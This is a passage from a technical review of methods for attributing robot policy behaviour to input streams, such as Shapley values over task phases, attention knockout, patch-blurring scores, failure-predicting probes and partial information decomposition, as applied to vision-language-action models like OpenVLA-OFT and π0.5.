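They did this because accuracy can fail to show that a model relies on an input. If a model uses the image but answers wrongly both with and without it, an accuracy-based score for the image is zero. The same would be true of a robot that fails with or without its camera, even if every movement it makes depends on what the camera shows.

On ordinary image captions, text's share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and between 56.6% and 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) later studied models that generate text and found that text contributed more than images in every task examined. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies the approach to speech recognition from sound and video, again scoring the generated output.

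Taking absolute values discards whether a token pushed the output up or down. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that the measure loses interactions between modalities and is sensitive to how the masking is done. Parcalabescu and Frank kept the numbers of text and image tokens similar to make the split fair, but the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT has 512 image vectors from two cameras and only one vector for the robot's state. Random errors in the 512 image estimates can't cancel once every estimate is made positive, so vision's share would be too high. Treating each stream as one player avoids this bias.

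An input can also change what a robot does without affecting whether it succeeds. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) give the example of an agent at a junction where left and right are equally good routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a large share of the credit for the left turn but none for the agent arriving on time.

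Beechey and colleagues hid inputs from the agent, let it act on what remained, and divided the total reward it then collected among the inputs. In one version they hid an input in a single situation, and in another they hid it throughout. Some inputs had negative shares, meaning they reduced the reward. This happened with the destination when a simulated taxi still had to collect its passenger, because a taxi that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to head straight for the destination.

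### Cutting a run into phases

Kim and Park apply the same principle to a robot policy in *IMPACT-VLA*, with final task success as the value. They study OpenVLA-OFT with four input streams: a scene camera, a wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction. Because a stream may matter while the robot reaches for an object but hardly at all while the robot carries it, they split each run into phases and give each stream a separate share of the credit in each phase. This approach lies between Beechey's two versions.

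The procedure starts with one successful run in which all inputs are intact, called the reference rollout. It then locates the moments at which the robot's actions change. According to Kim and colleagues, an action of the original OpenVLA has seven channels: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Kim and Park divide each channel by its standard deviation over the run. For each candidate moment $c$ in a stretch of the run, they calculate

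$$C_j(c) = \sqrt{\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\big|\bar{a}_{j,L} - \bar{a}_{j,R}\big|$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of steps before and after $c$, and $\bar{a}_{j,L}$ and $\bar{a}_{j,R}$ are the average values of channel $j$ on the two sides. A change counts if this exceeds 5.0 and both sides have at least eight steps. With 40 steps on each side, the square root is 4.47, so a difference of 1.12 standard deviations is enough. With eight steps on each side, the difference has to exceed 2.5.

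Since channels rarely change at the same step, the procedure merges changes that fall within eight steps of each other. It then moves each merged change to the nearest step at which the policy reads new inputs. With chunks of eight actions, a change at step 43 moves to step 40, because replacing an image partway through a chunk would have no effect until the policy next reads its inputs.

Half of the 30 tasks had five phases, nine had four, five had six, and one had three. The phase boundaries mark changes in the numbers sent to the arm, and may not match the point where a person would say a grasp ended.

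### Rerunning the policy

The players are blocks, each consisting of one stream in one phase, so a run with five phases and four streams has 20 players. To find the value of a coalition, Kim and Park restart the simulator from the initial state of the reference rollout and let the policy run to the end. They run it closed-loop, so at each query they take fresh images and readings from the simulator, then replace any stream whose block is not in the coalition.

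In the main analysis, Kim and Park replaced a camera view with the average image for the suite, proprioception with the average state, and the instruction with an empty string. They computed the average images from 150 rollouts per suite.

The phase boundaries stay at the same step numbers in every rerun. If a missing wrist image delays the grasp by 20 steps, part of the grasp may happen during the reference rollout's carrying phase, and the credit goes to the wrong block. Slow reruns keep the last phase's settings until time runs out.

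Exact Shapley values for 20 blocks would require the success rates of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ coalitions. Kim and Park instead draw a random order of the blocks and run the policy with everything replaced. They then restore the blocks one at a time in that order, running the policy again after each, until every input is real. This takes 21 rollouts. Restoring a block scores 1 if it turns failure into success, −1 if it turns success into failure and 0 if the outcome stays the same. All the rollouts in an order use the same random seed, which reduces the chance that two neighbouring coalitions differ only by luck.

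They average over 128 orders, which takes $128 \times 21 = 2{,}688$ rollouts for one task under one replacement rule. Across the 30 tasks, which have different numbers of phases, the total is 77,568 rollouts per rule, which is feasible in simulation but not on a physical arm.

Kim and Park tested this sampling on three artificial games for which they could calculate the exact answer. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true ranking stayed above 0.89. That error is small for a block with a share of 0.3, but the shares of 20 blocks can add up to at most 1, so the average share is at most 0.05. The sampling therefore identifies the few highest blocks much more reliably than it ranks the rest.

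### Which streams mattered, and when

On the Spatial suite, the wrist camera contributed most clearly near the start, and proprioception became more important later. On Object, the wrist camera was again relatively important early, and the scene camera became more important towards the end. On Goal, the instruction contributed prominently early on, followed by the wrist camera and proprioception.

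The dominant stream changed between neighbouring phases at least once in 25 of the 30 tasks, counting streams with equal scores as jointly dominant. Of the 92 changes in the dominant set, 37 replaced it completely, while in the other 55 at least one stream stayed dominant. With scores this noisy, some changes would appear even if no stream's importance changed, and Kim and Park don't report how many to expect by chance. The suite-level patterns are more convincing, especially for the instruction on Goal, where Jiang's and Chen's teams also found that success collapsed without a usable instruction.

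Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images in place of the average image. Between any two of these replacement rules, the rank correlation was 0.734 to 0.816, and the three highest-ranked blocks overlapped by 0.857 to 0.933. They recommend relying on the ranks of the scores rather than their sizes. By their description, though, they varied only the image replacements and kept those for proprioception and the instruction fixed. They also did not test frozen images. In Suh's experiments, switching from a black to a frozen image reversed which of GR00T's cameras looked more important after the grasp.

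The earlier comparison of closed-loop and immediate-action rankings was a deletion test, in which Kim and Park replaced one to five of the top-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell. They also ran an insertion test, in which they kept only those blocks real and measured how much success returned.

| Ranking method | Deletion (95% interval) | Insertion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) |
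| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 (0.743–0.846) | 0.082 (0.035–0.144) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) |
| Blocks in random order | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) |

The full Shapley ranking clearly beat the ranking by immediate action change on both the deletion and insertion tests. It had no clear advantage over leave-one-out on deletion but did better on insertion. The within-phase version, which Kim and Park call phase-restricted, divides credit among the four streams in one phase and leaves every other phase intact. The full ranking was not clearly better than this version on either test.

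Insertion scores are low for every method, as expected when only five of the 20 blocks are real and the policy receives replacements for most of the run. This probably also explains why the deletion scores are so close. If coalitions with few real blocks nearly always fail, most of the credit in a random order goes to blocks added late, when nearly all the others are already real. A Shapley value then measures almost the same thing as a leave-one-out score.

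The simpler methods also require fewer conditions. With five phases, leave-one-out needs 21, and the within-phase version needs 76, which is few enough to test them all without sampling orders. An engineer who only wants to know which inputs a successful run depends on would lose little by starting with leave-one-out.

Dividing the run into phases helped only slightly. Kim and Park added up each stream's shares over the run, replaced the stream with the highest total, and measured the loss of success. The loss was 0.915 when they treated the whole run as one phase, 0.931 with phases of equal length, and 0.948 with phases cut where the actions changed. The differences were statistically clear, but all three methods identified a stream that the policy could hardly do without.

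### Interaction between blocks

A Shapley value averages over what else is present, so it doesn't show whether two inputs need each other or can stand in for each other. To measure that, Kim and Park take an earlier block $i$ and a later block $j$ and calculate

$$I_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[g_j(S \cup \{i\}) - g_j(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random set of the other blocks and $g_j(S)$ is the gain in success rate when block $j$ joins $S$. The expression in brackets is what $j$ adds when $i$ is present, minus what $j$ adds when $i$ is absent.

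In the invented cup example, when the state is replaced, the instruction adds 42 points if the camera works and nothing if it doesn't. The interaction between the camera and the instruction is therefore $(84 - 42) - (0 - 0) = 42$ points, so the two streams are complementary. When the instruction works, the state adds 12 points without the camera and only 6 with it, so the interaction between the camera and the state is $(90 - 84) - (12 - 0) = -6$ points. This negative value could mean that the camera already supplies part of what the state offers, or that one input interferes with the other. The formula cannot distinguish between these explanations.

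Hu and colleagues use the same expression for two whole modalities. For classifiers that judged how two sentences were related, the term divided by the classifier's accuracy was between 42.5 and 52.1 in the three designs that mixed the sentences early, and 10.6 in a design that combined them only at the end. The late design was also less accurate, at 69.8% compared with at least 82.5% for the others. For sentiment in tweets, where the text alone was enough, the term was close to zero in every design.

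In the robot runs, the strongest positive interaction was between the wrist camera in an earlier phase and proprioception in a later one. On average, about 31% of a task's cross-phase pairs had negative interactions. For 1,046 of these negative pairs, the later block raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier block was real and by 0.082, about 3.3 times as much, when the earlier block was replaced.

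That increase is less informative than it looks, because a pair counts as negative when the later block adds more without the earlier one. Selecting the negative pairs therefore guarantees an increase if the same reruns supply both numbers. Kim and Park obtained better evidence by testing a smaller set of pairs again with new random contexts. The interaction was +0.182 (interval 0.136 to 0.226) for 52 complementary pairs and −0.066 (interval −0.106 to −0.029) for 38 pairs they labelled redundant. For 60 control pairs it was +0.006, indistinguishable from zero. Redundancy between phases therefore exists on average. But individual redundant pairs kept their sign less reliably than complementary ones, so a claim that two particular blocks can substitute for each other needs its own repeat test.

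Kim and Park argue that their full calculation is necessary because the within-phase version can't show how later inputs depend on earlier ones. However, they estimate these interactions from separate reruns, so an engineer could measure them without calculating the full set of Shapley values. Measuring every pair would still take 20,480 rollouts with 32 contexts per pair. Five phases and four streams give 160 pairs across phases, and each context requires four rollouts, one for each way of keeping or replacing the two blocks.

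### Getting back on course and getting the task done

Suppose the wrist image is missing while the robot reaches for the cup but is available again before the robot lifts it. The robot might return to the path it would have taken, or stay on a different path and still put the cup on the plate. Kim and Park measure these outcomes separately, using 32 reruns per condition. They consider only pairs in which replacing the earlier block had moved the gripper further from its reference path by the time the later block began.

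Behavioural recovery means that the gripper comes closer to the reference path once the later block begins, and that this block is responsible for the improvement. To rule out paths that would have converged anyway, they compare runs with and without the later block. Functional recovery concerns success:

$$\text{FRec} = \big[V(\text{early replaced}) - V(\text{both replaced})\big] - \big[V(\text{all real}) - V(\text{late replaced})\big]$$

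It requires both the first bracket and the whole expression to be positive. For example, success might be 95% with everything real, 90% with only the later block replaced, 85% with only the earlier block replaced and 30% with both replaced. Keeping the later block real then adds 55 points when the earlier one is replaced and 5 points when it is real, so FRec is 50 points, and the later input has made up for most of the loss from replacing the earlier one.

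| Recovery | Complementary pairs | Redundant pairs | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 20.0% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Functional | 6.0% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Both | 2.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

Behavioural recovery was most common in the control group, whose blocks had almost no interaction. A gripper's return to its old path is therefore poor evidence that a later input has compensated for an earlier fault. In the redundant group, 62.5% showed functional recovery without behavioural recovery. The robot could complete the task by another route in these cases, so comparing only the paths would have recorded an uncorrected error. The gripper's average deviation in redundant pairs grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres.

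The 81.3% figure is not independent evidence of redundancy, because FRec is the interaction term with its sign reversed, calculated with every other block real. Pairs chosen for negative interactions should therefore often have a positive FRec. Kim and Park acknowledge this and interpret the figure as compensation in that setting. The sample is also small, and the rate's interval runs from 64.6% to 95.8%. They count 29 redundant pairs from 29 tasks after screening, but 81.3% of 29 isn't a whole number, so the rate may be based on fewer tasks.

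### Starting from a failure

These measurements all come from one policy in simulation, with one starting state and one successful reference rollout per task. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of LIBERO runs on average, so successful references are easy to find. Because the reference rollouts succeeded, the scores describe what the policy relied on when it succeeded. Kim and Park leave failed runs, other policies and physical robots to future work.

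Shapley scores mean something different when the calculation starts from a failure. If the robot always fails from a given starting state, both with its real inputs and with all of them replaced, the shares must add up to zero. In the cup example, suppose the operator types "yellow" by mistake, and every combination that includes the instruction now succeeds 0% of the time. With the other rates unchanged, the camera gets 21 points, the state 3 and the instruction −24. The negative score correctly identifies the instruction as the harmful input, because the robot could at least guess if the instruction were empty.

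If the instruction is correct and the robot fails because the policy ignores it, replacing the instruction changes nothing, so the language stream's share is zero. If no other replacement makes the run succeed either, every stream's share is zero, which is also the result when the policy never learned the task.

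## Tracing each stream's influence inside the policy

When no replacement turns a failure into a success, engineers can still look inside the network and measure how strongly each stream affects the next action. Most methods for this need only recorded inputs and work equally well on failed and successful runs. However, it is difficult to infer from a stream's effect on the next action how it affected the outcome of the task.

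### Gradients where the streams meet

A policy usually turns each stream into a list of numbers before it combines the lists, at what engineers call the fusion layer. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these numbers is the change in the output per unit of change in that number. In MAEA, Jain and colleagues multiply the gradient by the number itself:

$$\alpha_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

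Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th number and $f$ is the probability of the policy's most likely action. The gradient is multiplied by $x_i$ because image and word features may differ in scale, which makes their gradients alone hard to compare.

If $f$ were linear, $\alpha_i$ would be exactly the drop in $f$ from setting $x_i$ to zero. In a real network it only approximates that drop, so the method is a quick estimate of zero replacement, and the meaning of a zero input is just as unclear. The estimate is poor where the output has levelled off. With two possible actions, the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred action. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so every stream's score is small when the policy is nearly certain, even if one clear image made it certain.

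Each stream has many such scores, and comparing streams means pooling them into one number. Suppose the vision vector has 400 scores of 0.01 and the language vector has four scores of 0.5:

| Pooling | Vision | Language | Vision's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of magnitudes (L1) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Root of the sum of squares (L2) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Largest magnitude (maximum) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
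| L1 divided by vector length | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |

Depending on the pooling rule, the same gradients make vision the main stream or a negligible one. Jain and colleagues chose L2 because it counts every dimension but gives little weight to the many scores near zero. They did not divide by vector length because they wanted the result to reflect how many features the designers gave each stream. They acknowledge that the choice of pooling rule may affect the result, and that comparing a policy that uses 128-number vectors with one that uses 768-number vectors would require rescaling. Like MM-SHAP, all four rules discard the sign of each score.

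The method was applied to four policies trained on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as making a cup of coffee. The policies received the current image, the instruction and the robot's previous action, but no proprioception.

| Policy | Shares before training | Shares after training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Balanced, leaning towards vision |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Slightly favours language |
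| Episodic Transformer | Mostly previous action and vision | Strongly favours vision |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Balanced, leaning towards vision |

Three of the four networks had skewed shares before training, when their weights were random. A large share for one stream may therefore come from the architecture, and a trained policy's shares mean little unless they are compared with the same network's shares before training. Jain and colleagues attribute the change in shares to the training data. They also note that the better policies started out less skewed, but this is weak evidence for a link because there were only four policies and they differed in many other ways.

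The trained shares were calculated on 100 expert trajectories rather than the policies' own, because the policies often got stuck in irrelevant situations such as facing a wall. This keeps the inputs close to the training data but leaves out the moments someone diagnosing a failure would want to examine.

### Blocking one group of tokens from another

Most VLAs are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a token updates itself with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights are called attention. Attention knockout sets chosen weights to zero and leaves the rest of the network alone:

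$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V;M) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values that the layer computes from its tokens, and $d$ is their dimension. Setting $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ stops token $i$ from receiving anything from token $j$ in that layer.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, applied knockouts to π0.5 and OpenVLA and measured success in closed loop, over 200 episodes per suite. They distinguished between two stages. The network first processes the images and text into a shared context, and the action tokens then draw on that context. These are the results of blocking a route in every layer:

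| Policy and blocked route | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5, text to actions | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, images to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, between images and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, between images and text, and text to actions | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
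| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA, text to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, images to actions | 44.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language, but the Goal results suggest a different reading. Only the instruction specifies the task in that suite, yet π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of runs with its actions cut off from the text. The instruction must have reached the actions another way, probably through the image tokens, which can absorb it in the first stage. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to 11.5%, close to the one-in-ten chance level. After the first stage, the image tokens therefore carry language as well as vision, and cutting them off removes both. A knockout can thus identify which positions in the sequence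 matter without identifying which input stream does.

On Long, success fell to zero when the exchange between images and text was blocked, but recovered to 71.5% when the actions were also cut off from the text. Missing information can't explain the drop to zero, because the policy had even less information in the second case. The more likely explanation is that text tokens that have never mixed with images are unlike anything in training and disrupt the actions that draw on them, as an unfamiliar input would.

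The text also includes formatting, such as the marker that opens the sequence and the line break that ends it. On Long, blocking π0.5's actions from the words of the instruction lowered success by 7.5 points, blocking them from the two formatting tokens lowered it by 36.0, and blocking them from all the text lowered it by 54.5. Much of the apparent reliance on language is therefore reliance on formatting. For OpenVLA, the blocked text includes a fixed question wrapped around the instruction, and no condition blocks the instruction alone, so its scores of zero don't show how much it needs the instruction. OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of Spatial runs with its actions cut off from the images, probably because its text tokens come after the image tokens and can gather information from them.

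On Long, knocking out images at π0.5's most vulnerable layer reduced success to 4%, while knocking out text at any layer had little effect. OpenVLA was vulnerable to knockouts over broader ranges of layers.

None of these results concern proprioception, because the version of π0.5 that Shi and colleagues analysed had no tokens for the robot's state. They also caution that a knockout tests whether a route is necessary under that intervention, and that the failures it causes are not equivalent to natural ones.

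### Blurring parts of the image

In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, the intervention is on the images themselves. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) estimates how much each patch of a camera image affects the action. They blur a random selection of patches, query the policy, and record how far the new action lies from the original one. After $N$ random masks, the score of patch $i$ is

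$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{*}\big\|^2$$

where $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the patch sharp and 0 if it blurs it, $p$ is the probability of leaving a patch sharp, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the action with mask $k$, and $a^{*}$ is the action with intact images. The score estimates the average squared change in the action when patch $i$ is blurred. With 100 masks, it took 5.18 seconds for each moment analysed, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary query.

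An irrelevant patch's expected score is the average change over all masks rather than zero, because the same masks blur other patches too. Subtracting that average from any patch's score leaves $p$ times the difference that blurring the patch makes, so the raw scores are inflated but their ranking is meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues define influence more generally as the shift in the policy's whole probability distribution over actions, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The squared change in the action can stand in for this under certain conditions. If the distribution is Gaussian, with the same fixed spread $\sigma$ in every direction, then

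$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average actions before and after the intervention. The policy must also favour a single course of action. Suppose a box stands between the gripper and the cup, and the robot can go round it on either side. Blurring one patch might switch the choice from left to right, which changes the action a great deal although both routes reach the cup. Zhang and colleagues accept that their score is invalid in such cases. They tested it on π0.5, which generates actions by a method called flow matching that doesn't guarantee a Gaussian, and argue that its movements in their tasks follow one dominant path.

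From these scores they calculate the Nuisance Mass Ratio, the fraction of the most influential patches that lie on things irrelevant to the task:

$$\text{NMR} = \frac{|H \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H|}$$

$H$ is the set of top-scoring patches and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ is the nuisance region, which includes walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The simulator labels this region. On a physical robot, a segmentation model would have to label it, and its errors would affect the ratio.

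The team trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59.07% of runs on the familiar tasks and 24.00% on the new ones. Across tasks and random seeds, the ratio for the top 10% of patches had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so the policy did worse on tasks where irrelevant regions influenced it more. This was the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs the team tried, and the 205 data points come from only 41 tasks. The ratio may well help predict which tasks will go badly, but the correlation doesn't show that removing the influence of irrelevant regions would improve performance. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a policy that hasn't learned a new task may respond to the whole image more or less at random. Small objects could also produce the same correlation, because they leave more of the image as background and are harder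 to grasp.

The definition of ISS also covers instruction tokens, but the procedure used in the experiments blurs only images. It can compare image regions or camera views, but it doesn't show how influence is divided among vision, language and proprioception.

### Influence on the action and success at the task

In Kim and Park's deletion test, influence on the next action was a useful but incomplete predictor of what happened to the task. Attention maps are even less reliable. On the Long suite, Shi and colleagues found that the image patch receiving the most attention was on the robot or a task object 96% of the time for OpenVLA and 63% of the time for π0.5. Yet OpenVLA succeeded less often, in 58.0% of their unblocked runs on that suite, compared with 93.5% for π0.5.

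The size of a change in the action is a poor guide to its consequences. A shadow might shift the arm's path by two centimetres in open space, where the policy will correct it using later images. Closing the gripper slightly too early changes only one number in the action, but the robot may fail to grasp the cup. The squared difference between actions can therefore be larger for the shadow than for the gripper error.

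A stream's influence can also be equally strong whether its input is right or wrong. In a policy that follows instructions closely, "yellow" typed by mistake affects the actions as much as the correct "white" would. Low influence does harm only where the task needs that stream. Interpreting an influence score therefore requires knowing what the task needs and whether the input was correct.

Shi and colleagues tested the importance of image regions more directly by hiding them throughout closed-loop runs. Painting over the gripper in the background colour lowered π0.5's average success by 52.9 points, while painting it black lowered success by only 6.7 points. A black patch still shows where the gripper is, so the policy seems to need the gripper's position and outline much more than its appearance.

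### Signals that predict failure

Internal signals can also predict that a run will fail. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang and Mokalla, 2026) recorded π0.5's attention weights and the activations of its action-generating part on LIBERO tasks, then fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that recover a quantity from the activations. The confidence of the probe for movement direction predicted failure best. Attention features were also predictive, and the probe for the gripper's state was weaker. A comparison with probes trained on random labels indicated that the direction labels themselves mattered.

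The signal may predict failure because a policy without a clear next movement is likely to fail. But a blurred image, an ambiguous instruction or an unfamiliar arm position could each leave the policy in that condition. If the signal is a common effect of faults in any stream, it doesn't indicate which stream to repair. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025), an earlier detector, doesn't identify the faulty stream either, because it reduces a VLA's internal features to one number, the likelihood of failure.

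A probe can predict a failure without identifying its cause. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced success on five Long tasks from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a probe on one layer gave steps shortly before the failure higher scores than other steps 97.2% of the time. The rectangle was there at every step, so its presence alone can't explain why the scores rose towards the failure. The probe must have been responding to something that developed later, such as the arm drifting off course or the robot stalling.

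Mahato and Ren say that a high score doesn't locate the mechanism of failure. Their probe may partly recognise familiar starting positions, because they fitted and tested it on runs that shared tasks, starting states and random seed. The score fell to 68.9%, where chance is 50%, when the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a rectangle. The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were undisturbed.

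Elapsed time can make a detector look better than it is. In the test data for *Making two action heads agree* (2026), every failed run lasted the full 250 steps while successful runs ended earlier, so a score that simply grew with time would have separated failures from successes. The study therefore added comparisons at fixed times and bases its interpretation on those.

*ActProbe* (2026) detects failures using only the actions that the policy sends to the robot, without access to the inputs or the network's internals. On tasks seen in training, its scores for separating failures from successes ranged from 76.5% to 98.6%, depending on the policy and on how early it had to decide. Jerky or hesitant movement can reveal a problem, whichever stream caused it.

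Probes can also recover information that doesn't affect the robot's actions, as Jiang and colleagues' classifiers did. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used internal representations to tell prompts apart with 99.3% accuracy, even though the robot's behaviour didn't change with the prompt.

Some detectors try to classify failures as well as predict them. In one simulated test, the method in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) ranked the correct type highest in 41.0% of familiar cases and 27.2% of unfamiliar ones at its first alarm. As with Kwon and colleagues' failure modes, even a correct label wouldn't show which input stream caused the failure.

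## Dividing information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

A probe can show how well one stream predicts an action, but not whether another stream predicts it just as well. Partial information decomposition (PID) measures this overlap by dividing the information that two streams together provide about a target, such as the robot's next action, into four parts. The redundant part is available from either stream alone, each stream has a unique part, and the synergistic part is available only from both together.

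### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity $Y$ is before anyone observes it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If the correct reach is to the left in half of all runs and to the right in the other half, the entropy of the direction is 1 bit. If the correct reach is to the left in 90% of runs, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "left" is usually correct.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

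$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction that $X_1$ brings to someone who already knows $X_2$:

$$I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = H(Y \mid X_2) - H(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$$

These two quantities can differ greatly for the same stream. Suppose the white cup is placed on the left or right at random, with the yellow cup on the other side, and the operator asks for either colour at random. Given the instruction alone, the robot is equally likely to need to reach left or right, so the instruction's mutual information with the direction is zero. Once the positions of the cups are also known, the instruction determines the direction, so its conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

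### Three measurements and four unknowns

Write $R$ for the redundant information, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the unique information in each stream, and $S$ for the synergistic information. They have to satisfy three consistency equations:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1 \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$. Each stream therefore adds its unique information plus the synergy to what the other provides, but not the redundant information.

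In some simple cases, these equations are enough, provided that no part can be negative. In each row of the table, the target is whether to reach left or right:

| Situation | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras show the same cup on the left or right | 1 | 1 | 1 | $R = 1$ |
| The cups never move, and the instruction ($X_1$) names one; the camera ($X_2$) always shows the same scene | 1 | 0 | 1 | $U_1 = 1$ |
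| Both the layout and the requested colour vary at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | $S = 1$ |

In the first row, the second camera adds nothing to the first, so $U_2 + S = 0$ and the whole bit must be redundant. The last row is an exclusive-or, because changing the layout or the colour alone reverses the correct direction, and changing both leaves it unchanged. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) has an example that combines all three cases. The target is three random bits. One source has the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit scrambled with random noise. The other source has the second bit and the noise. The decomposition gives one bit of unique information, one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

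In other cases, the equations have no unique solution. Suppose the camera determines whether the robot reaches left or right, the instruction determines whether it grips gently or firmly, and the two choices are independent. If the target is the complete action, each stream supplies 1 bit and together they supply 2. The equations then give $R = S$ and $U_1 = U_2 = 1 - R$, where $R$ can be any value from 0 to 1. Recording more runs can't narrow this range, because there are only three equations for four unknowns.

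Defining one of the four parts supplies the missing equation. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) shows that, for any number of sources, defining redundancy for every combination of sources gives as many equations as unknowns.

### Competing definitions

Williams and Beer, who introduced the decomposition in 2010, started from redundancy. As *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) recounts, they set out axioms that redundancy should satisfy and derived the other parts from it. Their measure, $I_{\min}$, asks how much each stream tells about each particular outcome and keeps the smaller amount:

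$$R = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x_i)}{p(y)}$$

$I_{\min}$ depends only on how much information each stream supplies about each action, not on what that information concerns. In the example with direction and grip, each stream supplies 1 bit about every possible action, so the smaller amount is always 1 bit and $R = 1$, even though the camera's bit concerns direction, the instruction's bit concerns grip, and neither stream could replace the other.

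Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition in 2014 that avoids this result. They start from two tables, one showing how often each value of the first stream occurs with each outcome, and the other showing the same for the second stream. Redundant and unique information should depend only on these tables, and synergy should be whatever depends on how the two streams vary together. Let $\Delta_p$ be the set of all joint distributions $q$ that match both tables. Then

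$$U_1 = \min_{q \in \Delta_p} I_q(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$$

The consistency equations then give the other parts. Synergy, for instance, is whatever else the first stream adds to the second in the real distribution:

$$S = I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) - U_1$$

In the exclusive-or case, the target is "left" half the time for each layout and half the time for each instruction. Three independent coin flips would produce the same two tables, but the streams would then carry no information about the target. The minimum is therefore zero, and all of the real distribution's 1 bit is synergy. In the example with direction and grip, only one joint distribution matches the two tables, because each action fixes both the camera's bit and the instruction's bit. Each stream therefore has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy.

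Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, replace the search over $\Delta_p$ with one particular distribution, in which the streams are independent once the target is known. This gives an explicit formula for two streams, which they prove satisfies all the standard axioms. It can still disagree with the earlier definitions. Suppose the gripper should close only if the camera shows a cup between its fingers and the instruction asks for a pick-up, and each condition independently holds half the time. The table compares the decompositions in bits:

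| Definition | Direction and grip: $R$ / each $U$ / $S$ | Closing the gripper: $R$ / each $U$ / $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.31 / 0 / 0.50 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.31 / 0 / 0.50 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.23 / 0.27 |

In the gripper task, the two streams can carry redundant information even though they are independent, because either one can rule out closing the gripper. The amount counted as redundant depends on the definition used, so a percentage of "unique visual information" means little without that definition.

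### Whose action, or whose success?

The result also depends on the target. The main options are the expert's action, the policy's own action, and whether the run succeeded. VLAs like those of Zhao and colleagues learn to match the expert's action.

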